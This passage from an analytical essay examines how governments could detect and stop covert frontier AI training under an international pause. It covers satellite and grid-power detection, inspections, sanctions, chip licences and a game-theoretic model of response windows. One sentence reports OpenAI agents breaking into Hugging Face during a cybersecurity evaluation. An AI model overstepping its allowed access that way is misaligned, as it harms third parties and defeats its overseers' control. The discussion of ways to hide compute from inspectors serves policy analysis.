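This is less alarming than it looks because MIRI set the limit low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit in computing to train and was nowhere near a decisive capability. A project should therefore cross the limit long before it becomes dangerous. But a project with a large cluster would soon be far past it. In a month, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do roughly 250 times as much training as the limit allows.

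The draft also gives inconsistent deadlines for the smallest clusters. One article gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while an appendix allows two years for clusters below 100. The longer period is more believable, because Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a similar system of tracking and inspection, but predicts that a competent government could still hide a small share of the world's compute.

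### The enforcement breaking point

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a violator needs, so an inspection system that finds every dangerous data centre today might miss some in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

Enforcement involves preventing the misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Inspectors can check declared chips one by one, even if a violation requires only a few, and new chips come from a handful of factories. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight published proposals focus more on the misuse of declared chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a program that searched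 satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes nobody is trying to hide the facility. But Koopmanschap and Barten think governments cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner.

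More efficient training could soon make a dangerous run too small for satellites to detect reliably. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that 10,000 is the smallest number satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the run would reach the detection limit in about two years. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, this would take almost six years. Research restrictions therefore give inspectors more time as well as slowing the violator.

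Electricity records might help governments find smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100 chips with their cooling use about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night. A site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings across its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

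A site that shares a larger customer's meter is much harder to identify, so Parshall proposes random inspections of possible hosts. For a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over many small sites in the United States, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. By comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. If small sites could hide behind very large customers, about 6,700 inspections a year would be needed. A run of 10^25 FLOP, still ten times MIRI's limit, would use fewer sites, so finding one could take about 40,000 inspections a year.

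Parshall chose a two-year run because a project that started later with better methods would overtake a longer one. That figure assumes an agreement has already slowed progress. At today's pace, the longest worthwhile run would be about four and a half months, and inspectors would have to find it in that time. The method also depends on trustworthy electricity data, so it suits a government searching for private violators on its own territory. A government running its own covert project could falsify the records.

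### Seeing what the chips are doing

A declared data centre can also break the rules, and satellites cannot show what its chips are calculating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that if governments adopted rules on data-centre computing today, they could not verify compliance. The researchers think verification would be possible after five years of serious effort.

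Much of that time would go into equipment. Governments could attach monitoring devices to a data centre's network, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Building monitoring features into chips would take several years, because companies would have to design the features and then replace much of the existing stock of chips. Harack and colleagues judge that detecting and responding to a computing emergency is impossible to verify today and only "maybe" possible to verify after five years.

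These years of preparation do not add to the response time if governments finish preparing before a violation. But if they sign an agreement in a hurry, they will have to enforce it with whatever tools exist at the time. MIRI proposes stationing inspectors in the data centres from the start and keeping chips switched off wherever nobody can verify their use. This would remove most of the technical delay, but companies would lose the income from those chips.

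### Whistleblowers and interviews

Some prohibited work needs so few chips that counting chips won't detect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods in two well-known models. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

Governments would have to watch people instead. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could also report a hidden project, and Scher suggests paying them and offering their families asylum. The SEC, the US financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

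Nobody has published a useful estimate of how long it would take for an employee to expose a prohibited AI project. It could happen in the first week or never. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people involved, so it would fall if AI systems took over most of the research.

### Establishing the facts

In MIRI's draft, a government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The other government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the first government, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a particular site. Once the coalition's Executive Council approves the request, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch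 the site and search vehicles that leave it.

Inspectors could therefore enter the site about six days after the first question, if the Council approved the visit at once. By comparison, the Lytton Commission took seven months to reach Manchuria.

The Council could also refuse to order an inspection. It would need consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block a visit to its own territory. The League had this problem in October 1931, when Japan's vote defeated a deadline for Japan to withdraw its troops. A veto would do less damage under the draft, which also provides for the United States and China to run their own intelligence efforts and receive all the coalition's data. Refusing an inspection would add to the suspicion against a country, but suspicion is a weaker basis for drastic action than a report from inspectors who have seen the chips.

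The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Twenty is enough to check specific tips but far too few for the random searches that Parshall describes, so domestic authorities would have to carry those out.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher points out that no member has ever requested one. Members may fear retaliatory requests or revealing what their spies know. A 24-hour deadline for access does not help if no member requests an inspection.

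### Deciding what to do

MIRI's draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Each of these measures also needs consensus. In an emergency, the director of the coalition's technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training for up to thirty days, but a project already ignoring the limits will probably ignore tighter ones.

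The draft lets a member with credible evidence get around the veto by taking "Protective Actions" by itself, which the Council reviews afterwards. The member should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip these steps if time is short. One government can therefore act quickly, but it risks acting on bad evidence. If that government sits on the Council that reviews its actions, it could presumably also block any finding against itself.

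Large AI developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, while California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines apply only to the company's report and do not require the state to decide anything by a particular date.

A decision can take much longer. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an investigation in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, at least 108 days after the break-in, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is an imperfect guide to how quickly a government would act in an emergency, because lawyers need time to build a case and the immediate danger had passed. Still, most of the delay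 came after the main facts were public.

New legal powers also take time to introduce. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed the law only after someone broke an agreement, those 18 months would add to the response time.

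### Cutting the flow of chips and money

Once governments have decided to act, the speed of their response depends on what they cut off.

| Measure | What it cuts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export ban | New chips | Work on installed chips |
| Financial sanctions | Foreign money and purchases | Work already paid for |
| Cutting a data centre's power | Use of the chips there | Use of models copied elsewhere |
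| Remote disabling | Use of chips with the right features | Use of older chips |
| Seizure or destruction | The chips themselves | Use of models copied elsewhere |

Export bans and financial sanctions limit what a project can buy, but leave it with the chips it already has. Those chips last longer than Italy's oil stocks did in 1935, because oil can be burned only once, while a chip can work for about five years. A project that already has enough chips for a training run of several months can finish the run under a complete embargo.

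An embargo is more useful against a project that is still waiting for its chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The fastest plan for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, is to finish in twelve months. Enforcers would have to stop the chip deliveries within that time.

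American controls on China are the best evidence of how slowly chip bans work. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if only the United States stopped work, a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead in 2026 at about seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public American models.

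These estimates show that after four years of controls, Chinese developers were still within months of the frontier. They don't prove that the gap has narrowed, because their methods differ. Smuggling and distillation helped Chinese developers keep up. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

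The controls may still have worked better than the gap suggests. China has far less compute than the United States, and without the controls its developers might have caught up completely. The shortage could also matter more as training runs grow. A worldwide embargo with inspectors at every chip factory would leak less than controls that one country and its allies impose. But an enforcer with only months to stop a project can't count on a measure whose effects are still hard to see after four years.

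Financial sanctions have a similar record against determined governments. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Sanctions can make a project more expensive or discourage companies from helping it, but they work best on a government that wants trade more than the project.

### Stopping chips that are already installed

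The quickest way to stop installed chips is to cut their power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort for declared data centres, because the operator can shut off electricity to the whole building from a single point. If a company broke the rules against its own government's wishes, the police and inspectors could probably stop it within hours.

If the government is the violator, it controls the police and can expel the inspectors. MIRI's draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before it withdraws and to spend that time, under supervision, removing its chips or making them permanently unusable. That would work well with a government leaving over an unrelated dispute, but one leaving to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips.

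Other governments would then need a way to stop the chips without the host's permission. Scher and colleagues mention several options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, keep important data centres in third countries, or make chips that work only while several governments renew their licences. Licences would make the response time predictable. If each licence lasted 30 days, the chips would stop within 30 days of another government refusing to renew it.

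None of this is ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be available within months. They hope that engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years. Governments may also refuse the controls, because a switch that can stop a prohibited training run can also shut down hospitals' AI services during a trade dispute. Harack and colleagues add that it may be extremely difficult to prove that a new chip feature has no secret second purpose.

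Even a complete shutdown may come too late if the project has finished training. Someone can copy a trained model's weights to another data centre, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI models as well as how they train them. The project may thus reach a decisive result once the weights are copied, even if enforcers can still reach the chips that produced them.

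### Sabotage and military force

Under MIRI's draft, governments could sabotage a project through cyber operations, seize its chips or attack its data centres as a last resort. The main argument for allowing this is deterrence, since a government has little to gain from starting a project that it expects others to disable before completion. Keeping chips in a few known places makes the threat more credible, because other governments can monitor them and, if necessary, disable them.

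Force might also be the fastest option once a government has decided to use it and knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which began nine days apart. The strikes badly damaged the main enrichment plants, but Iran has since kept inspectors away from the sites, so other governments know less about what remains. An attack on an AI project could likewise delay it but make whatever survived harder to find.

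The main objection to an attack is that it could start a war. Members would agree in advance not to treat a limited Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it, but a state that has just broken the agreement's central rule may well break that promise too. If the state has nuclear weapons, other governments may decide that attacking it is more dangerous than letting the project continue. If it expects them to decide this, the threat of attack will not deter it.

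Fear of sabotage could also make a crisis more dangerous. A government might hide its chips or hurry to finish before an attack, as Mussolini hurried to win before the League could cut off his oil. Its rivals would then feel pressure to strike on weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues try to limit this danger by requiring the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. They also bar it from using the attack to seize territory or change the other side's government. These rules might reassure the government under threat if it believed the attacker would follow them.

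### Whether governments would use the tools

Critics of these plans can reasonably say that monitoring does not give governments the will to act. League members had a preliminary report on Manchuria in April 1932 and did nothing with it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, leaving open what response should follow and what would make that response a deterrent. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's AI, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

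One reply is that governments can agree on the consequences beforehand, when nobody knows who will break the rules and the sacrifices involved in acting still seem remote. The snapback mechanism did this for the sanctions on Iran. An AI agreement could set the penalty for each violation, and governments could pass the necessary laws and practise the procedures before it came into force. They would then spend less time during a crisis arguing about how to respond.

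But governments may weaken a treaty commitment before it is needed. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to break off trade with an aggressor immediately, and they weakened that requirement within two years. An agreement is more likely to hold if the penalty takes effect automatically unless somebody stops it. Chip licences could work this way, because a violator's chips would stop working when its licence ran out, even if the other governments were too divided to act. But lawful AI services would also depend on those governments continuing to cooperate, so a deadlock over an unrelated dispute could shut those services down too.

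## Calculating whether a response would arrive in time

A 30-day chip licence or a 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors is fast enough only if a violator needs longer than that to gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock*, published by the economist Li Gan in November 2026, compares these two times in a mathematical model. In the model, two countries agree to pause research that makes their AI more capable but continue research that makes it safer. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and the gap stays the same as long as both comply.

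### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Suppose the follower secretly resumes its research. The leader does nothing until it finds out, and then needs time to restart its own programme. It will still be ahead when it restarts only if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time.

The catch-up time is how long the follower takes to reach the level at which the leader paused. If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the left-hand side becomes the time remaining in the pause, because the leader will restart then anyway. For example, a follower that still needs six months to catch up when two months of the pause remain can't overtake the leader before the pause ends.

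In Gan's model, a six-month lead lasts twelve months. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but as the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely more on its own slower research.

These inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan chose the rate of copying to match these judgments, so the 81 per cent follows from the model and nobody has measured it.

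### Why growing compute shortens the time

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause and use them to serve customers or do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A country's capacity for research therefore doubles every year, even though it has promised not to use that capacity.

A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close, but its own research goes twice as fast as it would have on the first day. Because copying is no faster than before, the catch-up time falls by less than half over that year, from 12 months to 8.61. After two years it is 5.74 months.

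Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change in those two years, so it is easy to keep a detection standard after it has become too slow. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any violation within a year, which is just about fast enough on the day the agreement starts. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the inspectors found out.

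### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Being able to respond in time does not by itself make a government comply. It will compare what it gains by cheating with what it risks, and both governments must also think the monitoring worth paying for. Gan assigns each outcome a value, in arbitrary units:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
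| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Under the assumptions used here, survival is worth 1 and complete strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share the value of control equally unless one of them breaks out, meaning that it advances without a timely response. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

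Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating would rather race, for 1.0, than keep waiting, for 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. The amount of monitoring needed follows in four steps:

1. If the cheat has a chance *p* of escaping discovery until it is too late, cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2*p*. Complying is worth 2.5. Complying is at least as good if *p* is no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 per cent.
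2. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of none in a window of *w* months is *e* to the power −*mw*. To keep that chance at 68 per cent or less, *m* × *w* must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), about 0.383.
3. Monitoring at rate *m* costs each country 27*m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, about 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate it takes 18 months on average to discover a violation.
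4. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Average wait for a discovery (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
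|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would refuse to pay them.

### What would make the pause last longer

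Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until at least month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth signing.

A delay in responding shortens the agreement by much more than the delay itself. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, the last worthwhile date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two, the date moves to month 10.9, so two months of deliberation shorten the agreement by eight months.

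The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 32 per cent. Applying the same cut to the table of values would raise the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The follower would still catch up just as fast, but cheating would be less tempting and each country would pay more for monitoring, so the critical window would shrink to 5.44 months and the agreement would last until month 25.5.

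Another option is to slow the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. If it doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the *AI 2040* scenario that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, partly to answer the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that unused compute could fuel a race if the agreement collapsed. Limits on compute would also be easier to enforce.

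The time to respond is shortest when the two countries are similar. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price. If both countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, so an agreement between them can work only if a small lead is harmless. In Gan's calculation, the agreement could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed progress, but could not start if six months is enough.

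In the AI Futures Project's scenario, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier before a pause that lasts from 2035 to 2040. Those conditions look more like the case of equal countries than the case of a clear leader, and the five-year pause is much longer than either 12.4 or 18.9 months.

### Deterrence still lets most attempts succeed

The monitoring in the table is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of overtaking its rival before anyone finds out. Deterrence works in the model because what the government stands to lose in the other 32 per cent of cases is enough to outweigh the gain from overtaking.

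Preventing most attempts would take far more monitoring than deterring them. To catch nine violators in ten within the first 12-month window, inspectors would need a discovery rate of 0.19 per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At Gan's prices, that would cost 5.2 units, more than three times what each country gains from the pause. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, an attempt begun on the first day would succeed about half the time.

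A 68 per cent chance of success would be tolerable only if governments calculated as carefully as they do in the model, and the history of miscalculated land grabs suggests that they often don't. The model also represents each country as a single decision-maker. But an AI company or a ministry might gamble on its own, as Japanese officers did in Manchuria, if it expected to keep the rewards and leave the rest of the country with the risks.

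### What the dates depend on

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values given to survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. The model also assumes that discoveries are always true and public, and that the leader's own cheating would take a fixed 12 months to become decisive. If that time gets shorter as compute grows, the date can be as early as month 12.4. Even with good monitoring, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

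A high risk of catastrophe can make the agreement unenforceable. The table of values assumes a 40 per cent risk in a race, but Gan's simulation of a full-speed race from the start of the pause gives 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Racing would become safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and monitoring would cost too much by month 10.4, so the agreement would be enforceable for about four months.

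The most doubtful assumption is that a country loses once its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. So much compute has built up by then that the leader finishes in 3.6 months what would have taken 18 at the beginning. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

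The same distinction helps explain why Astral Codex Ten estimates that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade, while Gan's follower needs at most a year. The follower's own research goes no faster than it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, so compute is not the main difference. The follower only has to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and copying gets it much of the way, whereas the hidden project has to go far beyond that level without such help. A government would have to decide which of these two projects it was trying to prevent before it could say how much time it had.

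### Stopping the violator instead of joining the race

The countries Gan describes respond to cheating by restarting their own programmes, because they have no way to stop the violator. This leads to the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. An enforcer that could cut off a data centre's power would have a better option, because it could end the prohibited project and keep everyone else paused.

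The timing condition hardly changes. The implementation delay now includes the time needed to decide on a measure, apply it and wait for it to work, all before the violator catches up.

Stopping a project may deter violations less than the threat of a race does. Suppose enforcers shut the project down and both countries go back to the pause. Using the same values, the violator has lost the 0.6 it put into development and ends up with 1.9, compared with 1.0 from a race. To deter it, inspectors would need a 54 per cent chance of catching it in time, instead of 32 per cent. To lower that threshold, enforcers would have to add a penalty, such as confiscating chips. If the penalty left the violator with nothing, a 22 per cent chance would be enough.

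### Historical response times against the AI windows

The comparison below is only an illustration. It compares three response times with catch-up times of 12, 8.6 and 5.7 months, assuming that each procedure had to stop an AI project that somebody had just noticed. The League took 380 days to publish the report on Manchuria. Its main sanctions against Italy took 46 days to start and would have needed about a year to exhaust Italy's reserves. The third response combines a 30-day automatic procedure, like the one that restored UN sanctions on Iran, with an immediate shutdown of the chips. No agreement yet provides for this combination. The table counts 30 days as one month.

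| Response | Months after noticing | Start of the pause (12.0 months) | After one year (8.6 months) | After two years (5.7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria: report only | 12.5 | 0.5 late | 3.9 late | 6.8 late |
| Italy: sanctions and time to work | 13.5 | 1.5 late | 4.9 late | 7.8 late |
| Automatic procedure and shutdown | 1.0 | 11.0 to spare | 7.6 to spare | 4.7 to spare |

The Manchurian figure understates the League's delay, since publishing a report did not stop Japan and the Assembly's verdict took almost five more months. For Italy, nearly all the time was spent waiting for the sanctions to hurt its economy. Even if members had imposed them on the day of the invasion, the remaining year of waiting would have used up the longest of the three windows. Faster meetings would therefore not be enough for an AI agreement that relied on slow economic pressure.

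The automatic procedure fits every window easily, but only because the table starts when someone notices. The League noticed both invasions almost at once, but a covert AI project could run for months first:

| Detection delay (months) | Total with automatic shutdown | Start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.0 to spare | 6.6 to spare | 3.7 to spare |
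| 3 | 4 | 8.0 to spare | 4.6 to spare | 1.7 to spare |
| 6 | 7 | 5.0 to spare | 1.6 to spare | 1.3 late |
| 9 | 10 | 2.0 to spare | 1.4 late | 4.3 late |

Inspectors who take six months to find a project would be in time during the first year of the pause but too late by the end of the second. Assuming a fixed delay also makes detection look more predictable than it is. If discoveries come at random, as in Gan's model, a 90 per cent chance of shutting the project down in time requires an average time to discovery of no more than 4.8 months at the start of the pause, 3.3 months after one year and 2.0 months after two. Monitoring that was just enough for deterrence had average times of 31, 22 and 15 months at those same points.

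The likely delay depends on where the chips are. Inspectors may notice prohibited work quickly in a declared data centre, but they must first find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. But a project they miss then could stay hidden for a long time.

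A small hidden project may also need more than a decade to reach a decisive capability. If so, even a response as slow as the sanctions on Italy would leave almost nine years to find it. The hardest case is a rival that has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind. It would catch up in 4.4 months if it started when the pause began, 2.4 months if it started after one year, and 1.2 months if it started after two. In the last case, a 30-day procedure would leave inspectors about a week to notice the project.

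### Choosing the window in advance

Governments can also decide how much time they want and set the limits on AI accordingly. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes the same approach for a pause, with two to three years between the permitted level of AI and a dangerous one. Forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that a one-year target might leave only four months. The longer target is meant to give slow institutions at least one year to react.

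One year would still have been slightly too short for either of the League's responses. It would be plenty of time for an automatic shutdown if inspectors found the project within ten months. Governments that want to rely on slower procedures would need to set stricter limits on AI, which the essay suggests could be painful. Its author thinks AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without human help, and therefore favors destroying the weights of models as recent as GPT-6.

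Destroying weights could gain only limited time, because anyone can still start from the best model that is free to download. The essay estimates that such models are only six to eight months behind the leading ones, and Raschka's later estimate is shorter. Most of the two to three years would have to come from limiting how many chips anyone can use. The essay's rough guess is that halving the permitted number of chips would gain about as much time as requiring everyone to go back from GPT-6 to Fable 5.0.
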